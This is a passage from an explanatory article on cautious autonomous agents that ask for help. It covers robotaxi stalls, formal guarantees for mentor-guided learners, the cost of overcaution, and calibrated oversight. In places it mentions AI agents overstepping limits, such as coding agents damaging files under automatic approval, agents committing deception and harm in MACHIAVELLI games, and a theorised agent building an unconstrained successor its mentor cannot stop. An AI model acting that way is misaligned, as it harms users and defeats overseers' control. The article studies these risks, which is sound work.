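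The car could close that gap by pulling over if its request goes unanswered for a set time. Smith wants the industry standard to set a floor for what counts as a minimal risk condition, or stable stop. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

### Waymo's remedies

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, so it can respond sooner. In the example, acting after 5 minutes instead of 55 would leave 44 cars waiting instead of 187.

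The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason the signals are dark and reduces the number of requests. When hundreds of cars are unsure for the same reason, one answer can help all of them. Similarly, if a contractor laid the same blue covering in many buildings, an owner could decide once for every delivery robot. But if that answer is wrong, every robot that relies on it makes the same mistake. A regional label also doesn't show whether someone is about to step into a particular crossing.

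The third change is to let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", with fewer confirmation checks. How much risk this adds depends on how often staff would have told a car not to go. If they approve nearly every request, the checks mostly add delay. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests on their own before staff answer, which suggests that many checks are unnecessary. But outsiders can't calculate the added risk because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

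Staff can also give wrong answers. The same report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Removing a check therefore prevents some human errors as well as human corrections.

Cars can also proceed too readily. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, 2026, after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Paoletto doesn't connect these incidents to the changes Waymo made after the blackout.

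### The case for tested emergency plans

Waymo told the utilities commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for its rulemaking to address. The city disagreed, arguing that power failures, communications outages and earthquakes are certain to happen. It asked regulators to require each company to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet's size and consult local agencies about it. Companies would also have to share data on stops, test the plan in exercises with the city on request, and update it as their fleets grow. Smith has also called for plans that account for overwhelmed remote staff and lost communications.

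Exercises could reveal weaknesses that an alert for dark signals would miss. At the March hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the first-responder hotline. Emergency crews therefore had trouble reaching the company when they most needed it to move a car. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended service. A suspension prevents new trips, but cars returning to a depot still have to cross any dark signals on their route.

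California adopted new rules in April 2026, some of which took effect later. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. They must also report when their cars become immobilized. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatchers on hold a great deal, but it doesn't apply to requests for help sent by the cars.

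Two later incidents had other causes, and an alert for questions about dark signals would not have helped in either, which supports the city's case for broad planning. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure", so the cars stopped because of a shared fault, not because they were all waiting for an answer. China then suspended new licenses for such vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday.

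On November 18, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Some cars still got stuck, but having fewer on the road limits how many can need help at once, whatever the cause. It also leaves fewer rides for passengers, including when the forecast is wrong.

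## What can be proved about cautious agents that ask for help?

Extra staff and smaller fleets make late replies less common, but they can't guarantee that an agent will avoid disaster in a situation nobody foresaw. Several researchers have proved such guarantees for idealized agents that learn while they work, can make permanent mistakes, and can consult a mentor.

Most of these proofs compare the agent's total reward over T steps with what the mentor would have earned, rather than with the best possible total. The shortfall is called regret. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero as T grows.

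### Why an agent can't learn this alone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments with the same two actions. In the first, one action earns a point at every step, and the other permanently traps the agent in a state where it earns nothing. In the second, the actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by risking the trap, so no learning method has sublinear regret in both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

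Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone regularly resets it. Kosoy points out that algorithms that rely on these assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Kosoy's own agent has an advisor who can act for it. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates. The proof assumes that the list is finite and includes the truth, that the advisor never enters a trap, and that the advisor has at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action in every state.

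If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its regret is of order H^(3/4) and it delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. For a million steps, that suggests a loss of about 32,000 points and 32 delegations. But these figures leave out constant factors that grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, both figures would be about 1,000 times larger, and the bound on regret would exceed the most the agent could lose.

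### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that is unsure how its world works and considers many models of it. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will earn, so the agent's uncertainty about reward is part of its uncertainty about the world.

The agent ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then chooses the policy π that maximizes

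min over the top models ν of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is true. If we treat the three columns of the delivery robot's table as world models, a robot with β = 0.85 ignores the ruinous one, because the other two already cover 90 percent. A robot with β = 0.95 includes it.

The agent decides whether to ask by sampling a world model and a guess about the mentor's policy from its current beliefs, then calculating the value the mentor would achieve. It hands the decision to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

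Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of asking for help goes to zero. In their example of an agent outperforming its mentor, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 point and one worth half a point, and the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a robot ruining a floor. With high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause E, although the mentor might be. In symbols,

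P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true world model. The constant c is the probability that the agent initially gives a pessimistic copy of that model, divided by w. In this copy, all reward stops forever once E happens.

The proof works because the copy and the true model make identical predictions until E happens. No experience before then can favor one over the other, so if β is high enough, the copy stays among the top models. Any plan that causes E now has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses another plan if one has a positive value. If none does, it asks the mentor.

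The guarantee can require extreme caution. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the agent needs a β of 0.99975 for a 95 percent guarantee. At β = 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorems also assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that a program can recognize E within a limited time. The designer doesn't have to describe E. There is no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for complex worlds.

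### How many questions are enough?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of similarity between situations. Their agent sees a new situation x at each step, and each action a has some chance μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows what they would do. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own:

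R = Π μ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μ(xₜ, agent's action)

where each product runs over all T steps.

The first proven result is negative. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case R approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor always avoids one.

To see why, suppose floor coverings vary in shade, and the shades fall into 10,000 narrow bands. In each band, either crossing or going around is right, and knowing the right action in one band doesn't help with the others. Each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 bands. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

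The result changes if the mentor's policy is learnable, which roughly means that answers about some situations narrow down what the mentor would do in others. For example, if the mentor crosses every covering lighter than a certain shade, a single "yes" shows that the mentor would also cross all lighter ones. Formally, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. The situations also must not be too concentrated in any small region. If the class meets a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, an adversary can choose the situations freely.

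The agent also has to transfer knowledge between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

where m(x) is what the mentor would do in situation x, and L is a constant. In words, doing what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do here. This holds in the example with 10,000 bands too, so similarity isn't enough without a learnable policy.

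One part of the algorithm predicts the mentor's action and tests its predictions by asking questions at random times. The other part asks for help whenever the predicted action is unlike anything the mentor has done in a nearby situation. The first part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits the danger of each. If L is 0.1 and the nearest relevant answer is 0.01 away, a mistake adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, so 50 such mistakes add at most 5 percent.

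If n features describe each situation, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T, and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question therefore both go to zero as T grows.

### When an action changes everything after it

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same situations, whatever the agent did earlier. Plaut and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025. In their model, the agent and the mentor start in the same state, but each one's later states depend on its own actions, so an agent that enters a trap misses all the reward the mentor goes on to earn.

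The proof builds on the earlier result. Roughly, it counts a step as catastrophic if the agent ends up somewhere the mentor's action would not have led. If R bounds the expected total of these departures, the regret in points is at most

(T + 1) · R

because the agent can lose at most 1 point at each step. With 10,000 steps and R = 0.01, the regret is at most about 100 points. R itself shrinks as T grows, so the regret is sublinear. This argument assumes that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to a similar range of next states, and earns a similar reward. A second version of the proof drops the assumption about rewards.

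Regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows what this means for the questions, leaving out constants.

| Features describing a situation | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until that share falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These figures come from upper bounds, so an agent might ask much less often. Plaut and colleagues expect giving the agent a set of examples before it starts would help considerably. Even so, the guarantee is not very informative for a robot whose camera supplies thousands of numbers.

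The agent also needs an accurate measure of distance, which is as demanding a requirement as perfect novelty detection. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure has to place them far apart. The delivery robot's measure would have to separate a dry floor coating from a wet one that looks the same. Ensemble penalties have a similar weakness when all the models miss the same difference.

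### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get cautious behavior from an agent that maximizes its expected reward. Real rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for a large negative reward, −L, that it has never seen. After a long run of good rewards, the agent becomes confident that familiar behavior is safe. In a new kind of situation it can't rule out −L, and since its rewards are already good, it has little to gain by taking the risk.

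The agent hands control to a mentor whenever

V\* ≤ −1

where V\* is the highest expected score it thinks it can get, as a discounted average per step. If p is the probability that every later reward will be −L, then V\* is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent therefore hands over control by the time p reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 2 percent for L = 99 and 0.2 percent for L = 999.

The agent also hands over control at random times so that it can learn from its mentors. At step t it does this with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor then acts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.9, these sessions take up at most 35 percent of the first million steps on average, and at most 5 percent of the first billion.

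Ebtekar and Cohen prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3 + ε) for any ε above zero. It limits the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than those of its best mentor. Cohen and Hutter did not prove such a rate.

For safety, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent will never cause E before one of its mentors does. Protection against an event that takes one more bit to describe therefore requires twice the L. The expected number of safety handovers is at most (L/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/w), where w is again the initial probability of the true world. That limit doesn't grow with T, but it doubles whenever L does. With L = 99, γ = 0.99 and w of about one in a million, it is roughly 137,000 steps.

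No computer can run this agent exactly. It also avoids new events, good or bad, so it may pass up achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### What the mentor has to do

| Result | Requirement for the mentor | Main other assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Avoids every trap and sometimes takes the best action | A finite list of hypotheses includes the truth |
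| Cohen and Hutter | Doesn't cause the event | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the candidates |
| Plaut and colleagues, separate situations | Follows a fixed, learnable policy | Similar situations carry similar risks |
| Plaut and colleagues, irreversible actions | Follows a fixed, learnable policy | Similar situations lead to similar places |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Doesn't cause the event | The event has a short description |

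The mentor doesn't have to be the best possible decision-maker or recognize every danger. But most of these guarantees compare the agent to its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can meet them and still be reckless.

In all five models, the mentor responds within the same step. If the robot can pause without changing anything, a reply an hour later may be just as good. But the proofs don't cover cases where waiting does harm.

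### If nobody answers

None of these papers proves what happens when a question goes unanswered. What follows is an inference from the way their proofs work.

Cohen and Hutter's agent can have many requests for help go unanswered without becoming unsafe. If it asks because the mentor might do better, but nobody answers, it can follow its worst-case plan. The safety proof still applies because its bound on the agent's beliefs holds under any policy. However, the agent loses a chance to learn and may never match its mentor.

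The guarantee fails if every available plan has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action over another, and Cohen and Hutter let it break ties arbitrarily, so it might cause the event it should avoid. They prove that this situation arises only finitely many times, but a single missed reply could be enough for that event to happen.

The agents in the two papers by Plaut and colleagues also ask for help for two different reasons. In the 2025 algorithm, random checks improve the agent's predictions but don't affect what it does at that step. If the mentor misses a random half of these checks, the effect is the same as making half as many, and the bound on mistakes doubles. If all the missed checks come at night, the agent may not learn about situations that arise only at night.

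Getting no answer is more serious when the situation is unfamiliar, because the agent has no similar example to limit the danger of guessing. If 30 such questions go unanswered and each guess carries an independent 2 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 45 percent.

The same distinction applies to golden handcuffs. The agent can put off a training session with a mentor and learn more slowly. But if V\* falls to −1 and the agent keeps control, it is acting in the kind of situation that the safety theorem rules out. A mentor with limited time should therefore answer the safety questions first. The probability of a reply matters most in unfamiliar situations, and an average over all questions may hide it.

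### Can a stored policy stand in?

A designer could store a safe policy on the robot and treat it as a mentor that always answers. Two of the proofs permit this. Cohen and Hutter say the mentor may be a human or a policy known to be safe, and Ebtekar and Cohen allow trusted AI policies as mentors.

The drawback is that the agent is then guaranteed only to do at least as well as the stored policy. If that policy is always to stay put, the agent could meet the guarantee by never moving.

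Combining people with a stored policy looks more promising, though this too is an inference. When V\* falls to −1, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent may hand control to any of its mentors. The stored policy could take over at night, and training sessions with people could wait until morning. The safety statement would still hold, because it doesn't depend on which mentor takes over. The regret bound would need a new proof, because it assumes that training sessions start at random times on a fixed schedule.

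The combination fits the other results less well. Kosoy's advisor must sometimes take the best action, and a policy of always staying put never does when moving is better. Plaut and colleagues assume one fixed mentor policy. A person who says "cross" by day and a stored policy of staying put at night count as one policy only if the robot's description of the situation includes whether anyone is available. In 2025 they also assumed that copying the mentor in similar situations leads to similar places, but crossing and staying put lead to different places. The robot would have to treat day and night as very different situations, so it couldn't use daytime answers at night.

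Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, come closest to a proof for an agent with no mentor. At each step, their agent follows an existing task policy or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0, while acting scores at most 1 and can score arbitrarily low. The score for acting changes only gradually between similar situations and is above 0 in the most familiar one.

Some caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that acts on its first step without checking for novelty can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is far from the familiar one, no method, however cautious, guarantees sublinear regret, and the agent should always abstain.

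Between these extremes, their algorithm abstains whenever a situation is more than about ln T from the familiar one. It divides the region inside that limit into small cells and acts in each until the results show that acting there is harmful. For n features, the regret is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

The second term is what the agent loses by abstaining in unfamiliar situations. For any fixed distribution of situations, the total is sublinear.

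This shows that a stored default can replace the mentor if the default is always safe and the agent can see how well its actions turn out. An agent with an ambiguous reward, such as the delivery robot, usually lacks that feedback. Without it, the algorithm would never learn to stop acting in any cell, so it would always act in familiar situations and abstain elsewhere. Its safety would depend entirely on where the designer drew the boundary between the two.

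A stored policy also has to be safe in the situation at hand, and Cruise's pull-over maneuver wasn't. With golden handcuffs, a bad stored policy has a further effect. The agent itself can cause an event for the nth time only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L · 2^(−K(E) − C)

If the right side is 20, the agent can't cause any of the first three occurrences, but it could cause the fourth. So if a stored policy ruins three floors, there is no longer a guarantee that the agent won't ruin the next one.

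## How much useful work does caution give up?

A robot can meet a safety guarantee by never moving, but then it delivers no parcels. The amount a cautious plan gives up is the highest expected score of any ordinary plan minus the cautious plan's expected score. On the blue covering, crossing scores 4.2 on average, the long way scores 3.3, and staying put scores 0, so the long way gives up 0.9 points and staying put gives up 4.2.

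Both losses depend on how likely ruin is. In the table below, the chance of ruin varies, while the probabilities of the ordinary and mildly bad cases stay in a 7-to-2 ratio.

| Chance of ruin | Best ordinary plan | Price of the long way | Price of staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Short way | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 5% | Short way | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| 10% | Short way | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 12% | Either route | 0.0 | 3.2 |
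| 20% | Long way | 0 | 2.8 |

If p is the chance of ruin, taking the long way lowers the robot's expected score by 5.33 − 44.33p, which reaches zero when p is about 12 percent. Above that, a robot that maximizes its expected score takes the long way anyway, so caution gives up nothing in expectation. These figures are only as accurate as the robot's probabilities, which are largely guesses for a material it has never encountered.

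### How the price grows

A small price adds up when the robot pays it often. With 20 unfamiliar floors a day, always taking the long way loses 18 points a day and always staying put loses 84. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, prove a limit on the total for an agent whose unsafe actions a person replaces with safe ones. If each replacement loses at most ε compared with the agent's usual policy, the total discounted loss is at most

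ε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 90 points. This assumes that the agent continues its task after each replacement. If the person shuts the agent down instead, the limit holds only if shutting down is nearly as good as continuing. A fallback that ends the task reduces completion most when the task is long. An agent with a 10 percent chance of stopping for good at each of ten steps will finish only 35 percent of the time.

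Caution also gives up more points over repeated trips, because a robot that never crosses the covering never learns whether crossing is harmless. Suppose the robot must pass the covering 100 times, and the owner can report each morning whether a crossing did damage. A robot that crosses on the first night and then acts on the owner's report earns an expected 4.2 points for that trip and 8.2 for each later one, or 816 in total, compared with 330 for a robot that always goes around.

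Most of that difference comes from never asking the owner, not from being careful on the first night. If the robot goes around once and asks the owner in the morning, its expected score is 815 points, only 0.9 less than that of the robot that experimented, and it never risks the floor. A cautious fallback should therefore leave a question for someone to answer later. If nobody answers, the robot keeps losing points on every trip.

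### When people switch the caution off

People may also disable an agent's caution if it interrupts them too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programming agent originally asked for approval for every file change and command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Some developers responded by using a setting that skips all permission checks.

Others leave the checks on but stop paying attention, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approve 97 percent of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 13 of the 16 users studied in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. The software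 practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described giving up on reviewing their agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

These workarounds remove the safeguard on dangerous actions as well as harmless ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the action had run under automatic approval, which some users turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the action's effects clear. Without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, these reports can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

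All this evidence concerns users who were present and overburdened. An agent that stops all night gives its owner a similar reason to change its settings. Suppose staying put prevents all damage to the floor, but owners disable the rule on three robots in ten, and those robots cross the floor. The average chance of ruining it falls from 10 percent to 3 percent, not to zero. A robot that goes around still delivers its parcel, so its owner has less reason to change its settings.

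Designers can reduce the number of interruptions without removing every check. A sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach, cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The system in *Options, Not Clicks* handled 42 percent of the agent's actions by reusing earlier approvals within limits the user had set. Participants granted limited permissions 46 percent of the time with the system, compared with 13 percent without it.

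Anthropic's auto mode uses automated safeguards to check actions in place of most human approvals. At business customers that adopted it, developers who used it completed about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). This gives a rough idea of how much work frequent stops can prevent, but the most productive developers may also have been the most likely to choose auto mode, so fewer stops may not explain the whole difference.

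### Side effects and reward in SafeLife

Controlled tests can measure more directly how much useful work caution gives up. Wainwright and Eckersley built the game environments in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to measure side effects. The games extend Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbors they have. An agent earns points for tasks such as building patterns of gray cells in marked areas. It can also destroy fragile green patterns, sometimes just by approaching them, but the reward includes no penalty for this damage.

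Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents on four SafeLife tasks. Some agents learned from the task reward alone. Others were also penalized for changing how well they could pursue other goals, a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which a program generated from random exploration. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green cells with how those cells would have developed if the agent had never touched them.

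| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

In the third task, the cautious agent also took longer, about 780 steps per episode compared with 472. In the other three, caution appears to have given up no reward, or even to have increased it. But the ordinary agent had trained for a limited time and hadn't necessarily found the best plan, so these results don't show that caution itself increases reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the cautious agent learn the task. They accept that avoiding side effects may always reduce the reward of an agent that already plays perfectly. They also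 tested the agents on the same levels used in training, so the results are limited evidence of how much reward caution would give up in a new environment.

A simpler penalty, applied to any change from the starting state, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks but also to less reward. In the task with random new cells, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. AUP's penalty is small for changes that are easy to reverse, so its agent could move a crate and put it back.

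The agent's behavior also depended on the penalty's weight, which Turner and colleagues normally raised gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. If the weight is too high too early, an agent settles on doing nothing before it has learned how to earn the reward safely. With a final weight of 0.5, the agent was more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving altogether.

### Adjusting caution after each step

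Designers can rarely work out the right weight in advance. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, proposed adjusting it while the agent works. Their method, conformal calibration, makes the agent more cautious after a loss and less cautious after a safe step. Overman and Bayati combine it with a penalty modeled on AUP. Their agent chooses the action with the highest value of

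U − λΔ

where U is the action's task score, Δ measures how differently a panel of overseers rates the action and the baseline action, and λ is the caution weight. After each step, the agent updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The loss ℓ is between 0 and 1, α is the target for the average loss, and η controls how fast the weight changes. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a loss of 0 lowers it by 0.01.

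Suppose the delivery robot gets a task score of 10 for crossing and 4 for going around, with penalties of 50 and 5. The robot crosses when λ is below 0.133 and goes around when λ is somewhat higher. In the run below, λ starts at zero and every crossing damages a floor.

| Trip | Caution weight | Robot's choice | Loss on each trip | Weight afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cross | 1 | 0.09 |
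| 2 | 0.09 | Cross | 1 | 0.18 |
| 3–7 | 0.18 falling to 0.14 | Go around | 0 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.13 | Cross | 1 | 0.22 |
| 9–17 | 0.22 falling to 0.14 | Go around | 0 | 0.13 |
| 18 | 0.13 | Cross | 1 | 0.22 |

From trip 8 on, the robot damages one floor in every ten trips, exactly the target rate. Over the first 100 trips it damages 12, because it began with no caution. In general, the average loss over n steps is at most

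α + ((λₛ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λₛ is a weight at which the agent causes no loss. For the robot, this gives a limit of 12.3 percent after 100 trips. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

The run also shows that the robot treats the target as a budget. It keeps returning to the covering even though every crossing has done damage, which may be acceptable for scuffed floors but not for injuries. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

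The method also needs someone or something to report losses. Reports can be late, but the delay must have a maximum. If every report arrives within D steps, the bound rises by D/n. A delay of 20 trips raises the robot's limit from 12.3 to 32.3 percent after 100 trips, but only from 10.2 to 12.2 percent after 1,000.

An absent owner may never report the damage. If the software counts a missing report as a safe step, a robot with a weight of 0.22 will go around nine times and then cross on every later trip as the weight keeps falling. If the software leaves the weight unchanged, a robot that was at 0.13 when the reports stopped will also cross every time. The designer could hold the weight high enough to keep the robot off the covering until reports resume, but the robot would then take the long way on every trip until they do.

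### Calibrated caution in a crowd and in text games

When feedback is immediate, an agent that calibrates its caution can keep much of the useful work that a fixed rule gives up. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area, using recordings of real pedestrians. A robot that ignored people arrived in 8.6 seconds but hit someone, and one with a fixed, high level of caution never arrived. With calibration, the robot took 16 to 17 seconds and hit nobody, provided the weight it gave to caution changed quickly enough. At the slowest rate of adjustment, it took 20 seconds and had a collision.

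A competing method calibrated its predictions of where people would be rather than the robot's decisions. It took 25 to 27 seconds and still had collisions. One wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian could make the method treat so much space as unsafe that the robot had to stop, and pedestrians sometimes walked into the stationary robot. Much of the lost time therefore came from uncertainty that was irrelevant to the robot's route.

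Overman and Bayati tested calibration on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that records ethical violations such as theft, deception and physical harm. A language model rated how much each available action would help win the game, and five weaker models acted as overseers. The agent had a loss when it committed more violations than the least harmful available action would have, so it had none when every option was equally bad.

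The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games. Percentages in brackets compare each result with that of an agent without caution.

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violation rate (avoided) | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: reward (kept) | *Pendragon Rising*: violation rate (avoided) | *Pendragon Rising*: reward (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% (100%) | 35.0 (65%) | 0% (100%) | 250.0 (57%) |
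| 5% target | 6.2% (71%) | 39.5 (73%) | 6.1% (80%) | 316.2 (73%) |
| 10% target | 10.9% (49%) | 49.0 (91%) | 8.2% (73%) | 332.2 (76%) |
| 15% target | 12.7% (41%) | 55.5 (103%) | 12.0% (60%) | 343.3 (79%) |
| No caution | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Always taking the baseline action lost 35 percent of the reward in one game and 43 percent in the other. At the 10 percent target, the agent avoided about half the violations in *Hero of Kendrickstone* and lost 9 percent of the reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, it avoided nearly three-quarters of the violations and lost 24 percent.

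The loosest target had no measurable effect on reward in the first game, where the small gain was well within the variation between runs. In the second game, it reduced reward by a fifth. A designer therefore can't assume that a reduction measured on one task will apply to another. The violation rates slightly exceeded the 5 percent target in both games, probably because the agent started with no caution and had only 100 steps to correct for its early losses.

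A language model judged each action for violations, so the agent never had to wait for feedback. The results show how calibration works when a judge is always available, but not what would happen if the judge became unavailable.

### Asking only at the risky steps

An agent can also give up less useful work by saving its questions for the steps where a mistake would be serious. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati model an agent that either acts or asks at each step, while a person either trusts it or checks the action. They give the example of a user who is hosting a party at 8 PM and wants an agent to unlock a smart lock for everyone invited by email, but hasn't specified which emails count as invitations or when the guests' access should end.

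If the agent guesses, it has an 80 percent chance of getting the guest list wrong and a 75 percent chance of setting the wrong duration. It loses 40 points for each mistake and 3 points for each question or check by the person. Finishing the task earns 30 points, a safe partial result earns 27, and stopping early earns 6.

An agent that always acts has an expected score of 30 − 0.8 × 40 − 0.75 × 40 = −32. One that asks at every step scores about −18, because it loses points for many unnecessary questions and checks. Overman and Bayati report a score of about 21 for an agent that asks only at the two unclear points. That figure deducts points for only one question and one check, and it leaves out the 30 percent chance that the person stops the task at the first check. Correcting for both gives a score between 10.5 and 12.6, which is still far better than either alternative.

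Asking selectively requires the agent to recognize the risky steps. Overman and Bayati trained two language models on similar scenarios, one to act as the agent and the other to stand in for the person. On average, the agent learned to ask at about 99 percent of the risky steps and 4 percent of the safe ones.

In the model, a question that nobody checks counts as permission, so the action goes ahead. If the host is away, asking at both unclear points therefore scores −38, even worse than acting without asking. If the agent could instead stop by itself and still earn the 6 points, stopping would score 38 points more than acting, so caution would give up nothing. Acting would be better only if the chance of a mistake at each point were below 30 percent.

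With this safer fallback, the agent should ask before stopping if a reply is likely enough. Otherwise, it does better to stop at once. If the agent loses 3 points for an unanswered question, and a host who answers the first question will also answer the second, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a reply is above a threshold between 31 and 40 percent, depending on whether the finished task earns 30 points or 27.

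## Do language-model agents hold back when they are unsure?

The agent with the smart lock had a score for every outcome, so Overman and Bayati could calculate when it should ask. A language-model agent usually has no such scores while it works. Developers use rewards to train the model, but afterward the agent has only an instruction and a set of tools, which are programs it can call to search a mailbox, edit a file or send a payment. The ambiguity is in the instruction. Mirsky and colleagues observe that people often state the result they want much more clearly than how much authority they are giving the agent. They may want it to gather information but not to make the important decisions.

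Suppose a user types, "Send the client the final contract and clear out the old versions," and goes to bed. Two files have "final" in their names. The agent could ask which one the user means, stop and report the problem, or draft the email without sending it. It could also do only what is safe under either reading, such as listing the old versions without deleting any.

### Testing both halves of the decision

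*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses paired tasks so that an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. In the other, a single change to the instruction, the tools or the simulated environment makes acting wrong, and the agent should refuse or ask. The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 environments, and each of 17 models attempted every task once.

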